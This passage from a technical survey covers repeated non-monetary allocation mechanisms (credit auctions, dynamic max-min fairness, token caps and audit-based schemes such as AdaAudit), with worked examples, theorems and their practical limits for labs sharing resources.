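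The guarantee is useful only over a very large number of rounds. The first agent's floor is 3.67 per round, and rotation would give it 2.67. Csóka's formula for what it can secure over T rounds is about 3.67T − 10.26 √T ln T − 13.25. This is negative for 100 rounds, barely above rotation for 10,000 rounds, at 2.72 per round, and 3.52 per round for a million. The limits are also loose. With 10,000 rounds, the first agent could report a high value about 970 times in a row before its account with the third agent reached the limit. Csóka considers the error far from optimal and conjectures that better techniques could reduce it to order ln T.

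### Securing the fair floor by bidding

In September 2026, Csóka proved that agents can secure the fair floor in the plain first-price credit auction that Gorokh and colleagues studied. Agents don't have to report a distribution, and the planner doesn't need weights or accounts. Only the bidding is complicated, since an agent's bids depend on its current value, its share of the credits still in circulation and the number of rounds left.

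Suppose C credits and m rounds remain, and the agent holds a fraction α of those credits. Let Q be the quantile function of its values, r the rank of its current value, and φ′(α) the rate at which its fair floor rises with its share. Away from the end of the game, it bids

(C/m) × [r^(−1/α) ∫ Q(s) s^(1/α − 1) ds] / [α φ′(α)], with s running from 0 to r.

For values that are uniform between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to (C/m)(1 + α)v, where v is the agent's current value and C/m is the average number of credits available per remaining round.

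Suppose two such agents start with 50 credits each and have 100 rounds to play. In the first round, both bid 1.5 times their value. If their values are 0.8 and 0.6, they bid 1.20 and 0.90, and the first agent wins and pays 1.20. It now holds 48.8 of the remaining 98.8 credits, or 49.4 per cent. With 99 rounds left, it next bids 1.491 times its value, and its rival bids 1.503 times its own. The rival will then win if its value is more than 99.2 per cent of the first agent's. The auction therefore moves priority towards the agent that lost, as the planner's moving weights did in the promise-based mechanism.

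The same example shows why the bid protects the agent. With a share of 1/2, the floor is 1/3 per round. Suppose many rounds remain and the rival side bids 1.5y in the current round, for some y between 0 and 1. The agent wins if its value v is greater than y. Winning gives it v now but costs it credits worth v/3 in future utility, so its net gain is 2v/3. If it loses, the rivals spend 1.5y credits, which raises the agent's share and is worth y/3 to it. Averaged over its possible values, the round is worth

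∫ (2v/3) dv + y × (y/3), with v running from y to 1.

The integral equals (1 − y²)/3, and the second term is y²/3, so the total is 1/3 whatever y is. If the rivals bid more than 1.5, the agent always loses the round but gains more than 1/3 from their spending. Therefore, no bid by the rivals can push the agent below its floor. The full proof applies this argument round by round and shows that the approximation errors remain small.

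The theorem implies that when agents are identical and have equal shares, every equilibrium of this simple auction becomes efficient as T grows. When agents differ, the Pareto price of anarchy is at most 1.283 in the long run.

### Why the winner pays its own bid

The analysis treats all the rivals as one adversary with a single pool of credits. This is valid in a first-price auction because, when the agent loses, the rivals' combined credits fall by exactly the highest rival bid. A single adversary that made the highest rival bid in each round would win the same rounds and spend the same number of credits.

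In a second-price auction, the rivals' combined payment would depend on how they divided their bids. Suppose the agent bids 1 and two rivals bid 1.4 and 1.3. The winner pays 1.3, whereas a single adversary bidding 1.4 would pay only 1. Rivals who compete with one another therefore use up more credits than a single adversary would. Csóka points out that treating them as a single adversary is no longer exact, so the theorem does not carry over directly.

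First-price bidding also prevents rivals from raising the agent's price for free, because the agent's own bid determines what it pays. In a second-price auction, a rival that correctly guessed the agent would bid 2 could bid 1.9 and make it pay almost its full bid, while paying nothing itself.

### How reacting bids get past the 0.6 limit

An agent's fair floor is always at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of its ideal utility, so a strategy that secures the floor reaches the general ceiling. This is above the 0.6 limit for the same auction, but that limit applies only to static strategies, and Csóka's agent changes its bids as the credits and the remaining time change.

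The difference is easiest to see in the hardest case for ideal utility, where an agent with a small share wants the item with probability equal to that share. Bids here are measured in units of the average number of credits per remaining round. Under Csóka's formula, this agent starts with random bids between 0 and 2.39. Lin and colleagues' static agent bids between 0 and 2.41, so the two strategies start out almost the same.

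They bid differently once the agent's share of the credits changes. If its rivals spend heavily and its share doubles, Csóka's agent raises its top bid to 4.36 and wins more easily. If its rivals hold back and its share falls to half, it lowers its top bid to 1.46, so its remaining credits last longer. The static agent keeps bidding up to 2.41 in both cases, so its rivals can plan their bids around that limit.

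### What the stronger guarantees cost

| Safe strategy | Fraction of ideal utility secured in the worst case | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bid in a first-price auction | 0.5 | A cutoff for its favourite rounds |
| Random bid in a first-price auction | 0.586 | The same cutoff |
| Request under the subsidy mechanism | 0.625 | The same cutoff |
| Truthful reports with pairwise accounts | 0.632 | Its whole value distribution |
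| Reacting bids in a first-price auction | 0.632 | Its whole value distribution and a new bid rule as credits and time change |

The last step in the table takes extra work and improves the worst case only slightly, from 0.625 to 0.632, but agents with more ordinary values benefit more. With uniform values and a share of 1/2, the cutoff strategy under the subsidy mechanism secures 0.253 per round at b = 8/3, while the fair floor is 0.333 and rotation gives 0.25. In the running example, the strategy secures 1.69, while the floor is 2 and rotation gives 1.5.

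These guarantees hold against the most hostile rivals, so an agent will often get more. A cutoff is also much easier to explain to a user than an integral. Software could calculate Csóka's bids, but it would need a good estimate of the user's whole distribution of values. With a cutoff, a lab entitled to one night in ten only has to recognise its best tenth of nights.

An agent that misjudges its own distribution may fall short of its guarantee, but the other agents keep theirs, because each guarantee holds however the others behave. This is an advantage over quotas, where a planner's mistake about one agent can lower another's utility.

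The other drawback is that the guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. Csóka's bidding theorem bounds the total loss by a multiple of ln T for many distributions, including all those with finitely many values, and by a multiple of √T for every bounded distribution. Both bounds improve on those for the report-based mechanism, but the constants in the proof are large. For uniform values, the bound on the total loss is 72 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), and the strategy in the proof stops bidding when fewer than eight rounds remain. With a share of 1/2, the proven guarantee after 10,000 rounds is only 0.263 per round, compared with a floor of 0.333. After 1,000 rounds, the bound on the loss per round is larger than the floor, so the theorem gives no positive guarantee. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the proof does not establish how the strategy performs over a few hundred rounds.

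## Theorems on equilibrium when every agent plays the safe strategy

A safe strategy protects an agent even against rivals who will do anything to harm it. Most rivals only want the item for themselves, and if they all play safe, an agent may gain by playing a different strategy. In that case the safe strategies don't form an equilibrium, and an agent's guarantee is only a lower limit on what it will get.

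The Competitive Subsidy Mechanism has this problem. Its safe strategy is to request the item in a fraction α of rounds, and an agent starts with αT credits, one for each planned request. When k rivals also request the item, a request costs b/(k + 2) credits on average. If many agents with equal shares all play safe, the average cost is b/e, which is 0.98 credits at the original price constant of b = 8/3. Each agent therefore finishes with about 2 per cent of its credits unspent. Leftover credits are worthless, so the agent would do better to spend them on extra requests, as long as it has some use for the item in those rounds.

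Playing safe also leaves up to about 37 per cent of items unclaimed when there are many equal agents. The more easily a mechanism lets one agent collect these items, the stronger that agent's incentive to stop playing safe.

### Dynamic max-min fairness

Fikioris and colleagues study a rule without credits, called dynamic max-min fairness. Each round works as follows:

1. Every agent either requests the item or does not.
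2. For each agent that requested it, the planner adds 1 to the agent's number of past wins and divides the result by the agent's share.
3. The agent with the lowest score gets the item. If nobody requested it, the item goes unused.

Suppose three agents have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and have won 6, 2 and 4 rounds so far. Their scores are 14, 12 and 20. If all three request the item, the second agent wins, and its score rises to 16. If all three request the next item, the first agent wins. The planner doesn't need to know the value distributions or the number of rounds, and no agent can run out of budget.

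An agent can secure a fraction of its ideal utility because its rivals lose priority each time they win. A round is blocked if the agent would not get the item even by requesting it. With equal shares, a rival can block the agent only while the rival has no more past wins than the agent. Each rival can therefore block at most one more round than the agent has won. By the same argument, rivals with unequal shares can together block at most about (1 − α)/α rounds for each round the agent wins.

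Now suppose the agent requests the item in its favourite fraction β of rounds. The rivals can't see its values, so if they block a fraction f of all rounds, they also block a fraction f of those it wants. The agent wins β(1 − f) of all rounds, so f can be at most β(1 − f)(1 − α)/α. Rearranging gives

1 − f ≥ α/(α + β − αβ).

With β = α, the agent secures at least 1/(2 − α) of its ideal utility, the same fraction as with the best fixed bid in the first-price auction. The total error does not grow with the number of rounds. In the running example it is at most 2.5, so an agent secures at least 1.64 per round over 100 rounds, compared with 1.5 under rotation. The guarantee also holds after every round, so the planner can restart the count with little loss when agents join or leave.

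### Asking for more than the fair share

An agent whose good rounds are nearly as valuable as its best ones can secure much more by requesting more often. Suppose an agent has a share of 1/50 and its values are uniform between 0 and 1. If it requests only its top 2 per cent of rounds, it may win just half of them, which gives it 1 per cent of all rounds at an average value of 0.99. If it requests its top 20 per cent, it wins at least 1.85 per cent of all rounds at an average value of 0.9. Requesting more often therefore raises its guarantee from 51 to 84 per cent of its ideal utility.

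Fikioris and colleagues prove that with uniform values and a share α of at most 1/8, an agent can secure a fraction 1 − √(2α) of its ideal utility, which approaches 1 as α shrinks. More generally, if the density of the agent's values has upper and lower bounds, and λ is the ratio of the upper bound to the lower, the fraction is 1 − √(2λα) for small enough α.

For an agent that either wants the item or has no use for it, the guarantee depends on how far its needs differ from its share. If it wants the item with probability p, it can secure

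max(α, p)/(α + p − αp)

of its ideal utility. For a small share, this is about half when p equals α and about 91 per cent when p is ten times larger or smaller. The worst case is again the one in which needs match the share exactly.

Every equilibrium of dynamic max-min fairness is therefore close to efficient when there are many identical agents with equal shares and values of these favourable kinds. The result is less useful than it could be because no one knows what the equilibria look like.

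### No equilibrium with fixed request rates

*Allocating Public Goods via Dynamic Max-Min Fairness* (Onyeze, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) considers static strategies, in which each agent chooses a request rate at the start and always requests its favourite rounds up to that rate. The paper proves that an equilibrium in these strategies may not exist, even with two identical agents, equal shares and two possible values.

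The running example itself does have such an equilibrium. Each agent requests the item only when its value is 5 and gets 1.875 per round, and no other fixed rate would give it more. But suppose a value of 5 occurs in only a quarter of rounds, and the value is 1 otherwise. The agents then keep changing their minds:

- If both request only when their value is 5, each gets 1.09 per round, and nobody claims the item in 56 per cent of rounds.
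- The first agent can raise its utility to 1.5 by requesting every round. It always has lower priority than the second agent, but it collects every item the second agent leaves.
- The second agent's best reply is to request half of all rounds, by adding a third of its low-value rounds. It wins all of them and gets 1.5, while the first agent's utility falls to 1.
- The first agent now does best to request only a third of rounds. It wins nearly all of these and gets 1.33, while the second agent's utility falls to 1.
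- The second agent then does best to request every round, the first replies by requesting half, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

No pair of fixed rates is stable here. In this example, the first agent's change initially helps both agents, although Onyeze and colleagues call the incentive to request the item in every round a tragedy of the commons. The second agent's utility rises from 1.09 to 1.25 because it now has priority whenever it wants the item.

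There is always an equilibrium in which agents choose their fixed rates at random. Onyeze and colleagues find it unconvincing as a prediction, because an agent would have to keep the rate it drew even after seeing enough rounds to work out its rivals' rates and find a better reply.

### Win rates in the long run

The calculations above rely on Onyeze and colleagues' general description of what happens when agents request at fixed rates. The rule can equalise wins relative to shares only if every agent, and every group of agents, requests often enough to keep up. Agents that request too rarely end up with permanent priority over the rest.

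In one of their simulations, four agents with equal shares request 10, 20, 25 and 50 per cent of rounds. According to their theorem, the first agent wins 10 per cent of all rounds, which is everything it asks for. The next two win 18 per cent each, and the last wins 27 per cent, more than its fair share. In every simulated round after the 70th, the first agent had the highest priority and the last had the lowest.

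To restore a form of equilibrium, Onyeze and colleagues propose a strategy called Win-Rate Matching for identical agents with equal shares. Each agent adjusts its request rate to match the rate at which the group has been winning items, with a gradually weakening pull towards the common rate that maximises total value. If one agent keeps to a different rate, the others gradually adopt it, which leaves every agent worse off, including the deviator.

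The gain over safe play can be large. With ten agents whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best common request rate is about 28 per cent. It yields a total value of 0.83 per round, compared with 0.62 under safe play, where each agent requests the item only when its value is in its top 10 per cent. The first-best allocation yields 0.91. Even for the worst distributions, agents get at least 1 − 1/e of their ideal utility.

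The theorem rules out only gains from switching to another fixed rate, so an agent that reacts to the history might still profit. Lin and colleagues also point out in their paper on competitive subsidies that Win-Rate Matching has no robust guarantee, so an agent that follows it gives up its protection against hostile rivals.

### A cap on requests

Lin and colleagues' work on robust equilibria presents the first mechanism with one simple strategy that is both safe and an equilibrium, at least approximately. Their Budgeted Robust Border mechanism gives each agent about αT tokens. Each request uses one token, whether or not the agent wins. When several agents request the item, the planner draws the winner at random, with fixed probabilities that depend on which agents requested it.

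If each rival requests the item in its favourite rounds, up to its share, then an agent has the same chance of winning in every round and cannot change its rivals' requests. It has a fixed number of tokens, so it does best to spend them on its own favourite rounds. Under dynamic max-min fairness, by contrast, an agent can request the item as often as it likes, and its past wins affect its later priority.

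With two agents, the planner needs to choose only the probability that a given agent wins when both request the item. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent with the smaller share should win 90 per cent of these rounds. Its requests almost always face competition, while the other agent's rarely do, so this rule lets each agent win 91 per cent of its requests. In the running example, a coin flip settles ties and each agent wins 75 per cent of its requests, for a utility of 1.875.

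With two agents, the safe strategy guarantees each agent exactly its equilibrium value. The worst the other agent can do is use all its requests, which it already does in equilibrium, and it cannot aim them at the rounds the first agent wants.

### Which winning chances are possible

With more agents, the planner must choose each requester's chance of winning for every possible set of requesters. For 20 agents, there are more than a million such sets. Border's theorem, a result from auction theory, shows which overall chances of winning the planner can give the agents.

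Let q_i be the chance that agent i wins when it requests the item. Suppose each agent requests independently with probability equal to its share, and the planner always awards the item if anyone requests it. A set of chances is possible if and only if every group I of agents satisfies

Σ q_i α_i ≤ 1 − ∏ (1 − α_i), with i running over the group,

and the two sides are equal for the group of all agents. The left side is how often members of the group win, and the right side is how often at least one of them makes a request. A group clearly cannot win more often than its members ask. The theorem adds that no other obstacle exists.

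For example, if the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the planner cannot let the two smaller agents win 95 per cent of their requests, because together they would have to win 47.5 per cent of all rounds, and at least one of them makes a request in only 43.75 per cent. The planner can let all three agents win 71.9 per cent of their requests.

In general, every agent can have the same chance of winning,

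1 − ∏ (1 − α_i), with i running over all agents.

An agent that requests only its favourite rounds gets this fraction of its ideal utility, and no mechanism can guarantee every agent a larger fraction for all distributions.

### Making the equilibrium safe

Different rules can give agents the same chances of winning in equilibrium but protect them very differently. Lin and colleagues give an example with equal shares in which one agent almost always loses against a single rival but always wins against two or more. With ten agents, it wins 65 per cent of its requests in equilibrium, as it would under a uniform draw. But if its rivals take turns so that only one of them makes a request at a time, it wins 19 per cent.

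The planner can prevent this by limiting what a lone rival can achieve. Two rivals who request the same item spend two tokens and block the agent at most once, so they block at most half a round per token. A lone rival blocks more efficiently only if its chance of beating the agent is above one-half. Lin and colleagues require that when agents i and j are the only ones to request the item, agent j's chance of winning is at most (1 + α_i)/2. Agent i's rivals have (1 − α_i)T tokens between them, so they can block at most

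(1 − α_i)(1 + α_i)/2 = (1 − α_i²)/2

of the rounds it wants. It therefore secures at least 1/2 + α_i²/2 of its ideal utility.

The hard part of the proof is showing that this limit is compatible with the equal chances of winning. This is easy when the agents have equal shares, because the planner can draw the winner at random from the agents who made a request.

No choice of tie-breaking probabilities improves the guarantee much when all shares are small. For any two agents, favouring one in their ties disadvantages the other, and an agent's rivals can always take turns so that it faces only one at a time. So at least one agent can secure at most 1/2 plus half the sum of the squared shares.

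Over a finite horizon, spare tokens weaken the cap, just as spare credits do. For 100 rounds, Lin and colleagues' formula gives each agent in the running example 87 tokens instead of 50. An agent could use the extra 37 on rounds worth 1 and raise its total utility from about 188 to about 215. Over 10,000 rounds, spare tokens would raise total utility by only about 2 per cent. The equilibrium becomes exact with an infinite horizon if the planner enforces the cap throughout.

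### Repricing the subsidy mechanism

In the Competitive Subsidy Mechanism, the planner can remove the spare credits by changing the price. For n agents with equal shares, they spend exactly their budgets on average if the price constant is

b = (n + 1)/(1 + n(1 − 1/n)^(n + 1)).

As n grows, this approaches e (about 2.718), which is 2 per cent above 8/3. Lin and colleagues say that agents underspend at the original price when there are three or more, but their formula exceeds 8/3 only with 12 or more agents, so smaller groups need a lower price. For two agents the formula gives 2.4, which also maximises their guarantee.

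Repricing alone does not produce an equilibrium, because an agent may also gain by requesting the item less often. Suppose an agent needs the item in only half as many rounds as its share allows and stays out of the rest. Its rivals then face less competition and spend their credits faster. Once they run out, the agent can win the later rounds it wants unopposed. The planner therefore sets a minimum number of requests and enters a request for any agent that falls too far behind.

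With this minimum, it is an approximate equilibrium for every agent to play the safe strategy. Each agent gets at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of its ideal utility in equilibrium, and can secure 5/(3e) of it (about 0.61) against hostile rivals. The minimum has no effect over short horizons. For example, with ten agents and 100 rounds, each agent plans about 10 requests, but the theorem sets the minimum about 21 below the planned number, which is less than zero.

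For unequal shares, the planner divides each agent into small simulated agents with equal shares. An agent with a share of 0.3 might control three of ten simulated agents. It says only whether it wants the item, and the planner then randomly picks which of its simulated agents make a request. The bounds of 1 − 1/e and 0.61 still hold, but the equilibrium can be worse than under the request cap. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and ten simulated agents, each real agent gets 65 per cent of its ideal utility, compared with 91 per cent under the request cap.

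The table gives worst-case fractions of ideal utility, ignoring errors that vanish over long horizons.

| Mechanism | Guarantee against any rivals | Value in the known equilibrium | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic max-min fairness | 1/(2 − α), above 0.5 | None with fixed rates for some distributions | Requests its favourite rounds |
| The same rule with Win-Rate Matching, equal shares | None proved | 0.632, against fixed-rate deviations only | Adjusts its request rate to the group's win rate |
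| Budgeted Robust Border | 1/2 + α²/2 | 1 − ∏ (1 − α_i), at least 0.632 | Requests its favourite rounds, up to a cap |
| Subsidy mechanism, original price | 0.625 | Safe play is generally not an equilibrium | Requests its favourite rounds |
| Subsidy mechanism, new price and minimum | 0.613 | 0.632 | Requests its favourite rounds and meets a minimum |

### How agents would get there

These theorems show that an agent can gain little by deviating when everyone else follows the proposed strategy, but not that agents who start out differently would learn to follow it. In the dynamic max-min fairness example, two agents who keep switching to their best fixed rate never settle.

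The request cap should make learning easier. An agent whose rivals request at steady rates does best by spending its tokens on the rounds it values most, whatever those rates are. It doesn't need to know how the others play or wait for them to reach equilibrium. This argument fails if rivals react to the history, for example by saving tokens for the final rounds. The repriced subsidy mechanism depends more on what others do, because an agent's credits run out sooner if its rivals make fewer requests than expected.

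Either mechanism may also have other equilibria, in which an agent is assured of only its guaranteed fraction, not the higher value in the table.

Fikioris and colleagues note that, under dynamic max-min fairness, standard results guarantee an equilibrium when values are discrete and agents may react to the history. Their own guarantees apply to any such equilibrium, but the equilibrium strategies are unknown, so a planner can recommend only the safe strategy to agents.

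## Theorems for a planner who does not know the distributions

The safe strategies in the last two sections work even if the planner knows only the agents' shares. Maximising total value is harder, because the planner must compare one agent's values with another's.

Suppose one agent always values the item at 2/3, another always values it at 1/3, and the planner does not know which is which. The first-best allocation gives every item to the first agent. But if the planner splits the items equally when both agents report 2/3, the second agent can win half of them by lying, which gains it an average of 1/6 per round. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) uses this example to show that a planner who does not know the distributions cannot guarantee both truthfulness and efficiency. Repetition alone does not help, because the second agent can imitate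 the first in every round and the planner has no quota to enforce.

Fixed shares prevent the lie, but with equal shares the two agents still produce only 1/2 per round instead of 2/3. Unequal shares would help only if the planner happened to favour the right agent, and would otherwise make things worse. Dai and colleagues note that no single set of shares makes the average loss vanish for every distribution.

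The loss from not knowing the distributions can be much smaller when agents benefit about equally overall than when some benefit much more than others. In Csóka's example with three agents whose values each average 8, the fair floors add up to 9.5 per round, compared with a first-best total of 9.94.

The planner could try to learn the distributions from past reports, but agents would then have a reason to distort their reports, as they do with quotas. Records from an earlier scheme are also unreliable if that scheme rewarded lying.

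### Checking agents against one another

*Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) assumes that all agents draw their values from the same unknown distribution. The planner wants to maximize total value but must give each agent a fixed fraction of the T items.

If the fractions are equal, the item should go to the agent with the highest value. If they differ, the planner adds a fixed bonus to some agents' values before comparing them. For two agents with uniform values between 0 and 1 and fractions of 2/3 and 1/3, the first agent's bonus is about 0.18. If the values were uniform between 0 and 0.5, the bonus would be half as large, so the planner has to learn the distribution to set the bonus.

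The mechanism works as follows:

1. Each time the number of rounds doubles, the planner pools all past reports and recalculates the bonuses.
2. In every round, the planner compares each agent's past reports with those of all the others combined. It measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which give the fraction of reports at or below each value.
3. If any agent's gap reaches a threshold, the planner ends the whole scheme, and nobody gets any more items. The threshold shrinks roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far.
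4. Once an agent has received its full number of items, the planner allocates the rest at random among agents who have not.

The other agents' reports in effect set a quota for each agent. Suppose two agents with equal fractions have values uniform between 0 and 1, and one of them reports 1 whenever its value is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. It wins every round in which its value is above 1/2, which raises its utility per round from 1/3 to 3/8 but lowers the two agents' combined utility from 2/3 to 5/8. But half of its reports are 0, and almost none of the other agent's are, so the gap between their report distributions approaches 1/2 and eventually exceeds the threshold.

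A more careful liar would keep its reports within about 1/√t of everyone else's. Yin and colleagues prove that its gain per round is then also of about that order, whether it tries to win more items now or to mislead the planner about the distribution. Over T rounds, these gains add up to order √T. With probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than order √(nT log(nT/δ)) in total by lying if the others are honest. If everyone is honest, each agent's utility falls short of the optimum by at most the same order.

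The dependence on √T is hard to avoid. According to *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025), which studies a related problem with payments, a planner facing unknown distributions and long-run constraints must lose order √T even when agents are honest. The constants are a bigger problem. With δ at 5 per cent, the threshold in the proof stays above 1, the largest possible gap, for nearly 20,000 rounds. Catching the liar in the example would take about 86,000 rounds. A planner could choose a tighter threshold, but the theorem would no longer apply.

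The method also depends on all agents having the same value distribution. A lab with rare but urgent needs would appear to be lying when compared with labs whose needs are steady. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that detecting lies among agents with different distributions would require a completely different approach.

The comparison also fails to detect a lie that every agent tells. In the running example, both agents could report 5 in every round and share the items at random. If one agent switched to reporting truthfully, its reports would differ from the other's and the scheme would end. Over a long horizon, the threat of ending the scheme can therefore sustain an equilibrium no better than a lottery. It also lets a malicious agent deprive everyone else of the item.

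### Auditing the winner

Dai and colleagues allow agents to have different distributions, but let the planner pay for an audit after awarding an item. The audit reveals the winner's true value, for example through a survey or a usage report, which puts the agents' values on a common scale. Because the audit comes too late to take the item back, the planner can punish a liar only by refusing it later items.

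In the simplest mechanism, the planner gives the item to the agent with the highest report and audits that agent with a fixed probability p. If the audit shows that the report was false, the planner permanently excludes the agent.

An honest agent never loses access. A rival can take an item that should have gone to the honest agent only by exaggerating, and each rival can do so at most 1/p times on average before the planner catches it. With n − 1 rivals and values between 0 and 1, the honest agent therefore gets at least its first-best utility minus (n − 1)/p over the whole scheme. As with the safe strategies, every equilibrium must give each agent at least this much.

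Adding up these losses shows that regret, the total value lost against the first-best over all T rounds, is at most n(n − 1)/p. The planner carries out pT audits on average. For two agents and 10,000 rounds, auditing 10 per cent of winners takes about 1,000 audits and gives a regret bound of 20. Auditing 1 per cent takes about 100 audits but raises the bound to 200.

### Audit frequency and severity of punishment

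A harsher punishment lets the planner audit less often. Suppose both agents in the running example report truthfully, so each gets 2 per round. An agent whose value is 1 would gain 0.5 by reporting "high". It would win with probability 3/4, and the planner would then audit it with probability p. If the planner suspends a liar for m rounds, the liar loses 2m. Lying does not pay if

0.5 ≤ (3/4) × p × 2m, or p ≥ 1/(3m).

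| Punishment | Audit probability needed | Average audits in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension for 1 round | 33% | 3,333 |
| Suspension for 10 rounds | 3.3% | 333 |
| Suspension for 100 rounds | 0.33% | 33 |
| Permanent exclusion | Rises as the end approaches | 3.4 |

The first three rows do not account for the end of the scheme, when too little time remains for a full suspension. An agent loses more from permanent exclusion when more rounds remain. An audit probability of about 1 in 27,000 is enough to deter a lie with 9,000 rounds left, but the planner needs about 1 in 29 with ten rounds left.

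Audits can therefore be very rare early on, when agents have the most to lose. The expected number of audits grows with the logarithm of T, from about 2 in 100 rounds to 5 in a million rounds. Nothing deters a lie in the last round, so both agents report "high" and the total regret is 1.

### Setting the audit rate without knowing the distributions

The planner in this example knows that an honest agent gets 2 per round. A planner who doesn't know this has to estimate how much each agent would lose from exclusion. Dai and colleagues' main mechanism, AdaAudit, does this by estimating how often each agent wins, because reported values are easier to manipulate than the record of who won.

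To turn winning chances into utilities, the mechanism needs a minimum value c. Dai and colleagues assume that at least one agent always values the item at c or more, and that the planner knows c but not which agent this is. An agent that wins a fraction q of rounds under the first-best must then get at least cq per round. The mechanism has five steps:

1. The highest report wins if it is at least c. Otherwise, the item goes unused.
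2. The planner audits every win by an agent until it has an estimate of that agent's winning chance.
3. When the planner makes an estimate, it asks all agents whether the figure is wrong. If anyone objects, it discards the estimate and continues collecting data.
4. Once nobody objects, the planner audits that agent's wins with probability 4(1 + n²)/(s q̂ c), or 1 if the formula gives more. Here s is the number of rounds left and q̂ is the estimated winning chance.
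5. If an audit shows that a winner exaggerated, the planner permanently excludes it and makes new estimates for the remaining agents.

The objections matter because ordinary statistical guarantees fail when agents can react to the data. An agent could behave honestly until chance pushed the estimate in its favour, then start lying. In Dai and colleagues' illustration, this can raise the probability of a bad estimate from 1/T to about 1/√T.

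If an estimate is too high, the planner audits that agent too rarely, and its rivals have a reason to object. If it is too low, the planner audits the agent too often. The agent can then object but has little incentive to, since an honest agent loses nothing from an accurate audit. If the agent stays silent, the planner does extra audits but loses no value.

Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with regret of at most n² for any number of rounds T. The expected number of audits is of order n³(log T)/c. In this equilibrium, an agent that would lose little from exclusion may exaggerate its value and win, but the planner then always audits and excludes it. Each agent can do this only once, so the resulting losses do not grow with T.

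This regret is far below the √T regret in Yin and colleagues' problem because the planner no longer has to meet fixed fractions. If reports are honest, the planner can pick the best winner without knowing any distribution, so it needs its estimates only to deter lies.

In the running example, dividing all values by 5 makes c equal to 0.2. Regret is then at most 4, or 20 on the original scale. Over 10,000 rounds, a regret of 20 is 0.002 per round, compared with 0.008 for quotas set with full knowledge of the distributions. If its estimates are accurate, AdaAudit needs about 950 audits in 10,000 rounds and about 1,900 in a million, plus those used to make the estimates. With 1,900 audits spread evenly over a million rounds, the fixed-rate mechanism's regret bound would be more than 1,000 on the rescaled values, instead of 4.

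When the planner knew the distributions, 3.4 audits were enough. AdaAudit still uses hundreds of times as many. Its formula includes a wide safety margin because the proof has to cover every distribution and estimates that are wrong by up to a factor of four. In a scheme of only 100 rounds, AdaAudit would audit every winner.

### Limits on any audit mechanism

Dai and colleagues also prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to n for some distributions. In their example, one agent always values the item at 2/3. Each of the others almost always values it at 1/3, but has a 1/(8T) chance per round of valuing it at 1. Such an agent has only about a one-in-eight chance of ever valuing the item at 1, so it would lose very little by being excluded and can falsely claim that the high-value round has come. Whether regret must grow as fast as n² remains open.

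A second theorem shows that, for some distributions with two agents, regret is at least of order √(T/log T) if the expected number of audits is below a certain constant. The constant in the proof is only about 0.0004 audits over the whole scheme, so the theorem rules out little more than never auditing. Dai and colleagues leave open whether a larger fixed number of audits could keep regret from growing with T.

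Both limits apply even when the planner knows the distributions. They arise because exclusion is a weak punishment for an agent that expects little from the future. It is still unknown how much worse a planner does without knowing the distributions.

### When audits are wrong

The conference version, *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* (2025), covers only perfect audits. The later version deals with two kinds of error.

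In one variant, a winner can distort the audit result by up to a fixed amount. Every agent then exaggerates by that amount, which leaves the ranking of reports unchanged, so AdaAudit keeps the same bounds. This requires that all agents can distort audits by the same amount. If one agent could pass off a value of 0.6 as 0.8 and another could not distort at all, the first could win an item that the second valued at 0.7. Dai and colleagues leave such differences for future work.

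Random errors do more harm, because they can lead the planner to exclude honest agents. If an audit goes wrong with probability ε, the bound on regret rises by a term of order εn³T(log T)/c, and the strategies form only an approximate equilibrium. For any fixed error rate, this term exceeds the total value of all the items once T is large enough, so the guarantee is useful only if errors become rarer as T grows.

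Suppose 1 per cent of audits in the running example wrongly show an honest winner's value to be too low. Under AdaAudit's formula, each agent then has about an even chance of losing access by the halfway point. If both agents remain honest, the total value averages about 2.3 per round, less than the 3 a lottery would yield.

The damage comes from combining permanent exclusion with far more audits than deterrence requires. If the planner instead suspended agents for m rounds and audited with probability 1/(3m), it would wrongly suspend an agent in about ε/(3m) of rounds. Each suspension would cause a loss of 1 per round for m rounds, so the average loss would be about ε/3, or 0.003 per round, whatever the length of the suspension. But the planner would need to know the distributions well enough to keep the audit rate that low.

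### Whether the assumptions would hold in practice

An audit has to determine how much the agent valued the item when it made its report, which may differ from how useful the item turned out to be. A lab might honestly report an urgent need for the telescope and then get no data because of clouds. Auditors can tell from usage records that a computer was busy, but not whether the work was important.

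The threat of exclusion must also be credible. In the running example, excluding one agent lowers the total value from 4 to 3 per round, so the planner has a reason to let the agent back in. If agents expect to return after 100 rounds, the threat deters them no more than a 100-round suspension would, and the planner needs about 33 audits in 10,000 rounds instead of 3.4. Yin and colleagues' threat to end the whole scheme is even harder to believe, because the planner would lose all of the value by carrying it out.

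The fixed-rate audit bound holds in every equilibrium, and an honest agent doesn't need to know anything about its rivals. AdaAudit's bound is much better, but it holds in one equilibrium, and others may be worse. That equilibrium also requires agents to know one another's distributions, even though the planner does not, so that they can tell when an estimate is badly wrong. Labs in the same department might know this about each other, but strangers sharing a computing cluster probably would not. Agents also face no penalty for objecting, so a hostile agent could keep rejecting accurate estimates and force the planner to audit every win by its rivals.

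## What changes when requests or values last beyond one round

The theorems so far assume that the winner returns the item before the next round, that unmet needs disappear, and that an agent's value today does not help predict its value tomorrow. In practice, an experiment may take a week, a computing job may be able to wait until Thursday, and a lab that is busy this month will probably be busy next month too. Long requests lower the share of ideal utility that a planner can guarantee every agent, while requests that can wait raise it. When values persist, promises of future items are a weaker incentive.

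### Requests that take several rounds

Banerjee and colleagues study agents who draw a value and a duration in each round. An agent that needs the item for three rounds gets no value unless it holds the item for all three, starting in the current round. The planner never interrupts a booking, since stopping a gene sequencer halfway, for example, would ruin the samples.

The plain first-price credit auction works badly here. In a quiet round, a rival can book the item for a long time at a very low price, and no later bid can dislodge it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore add a reserve price, or minimum bid, for long bookings:

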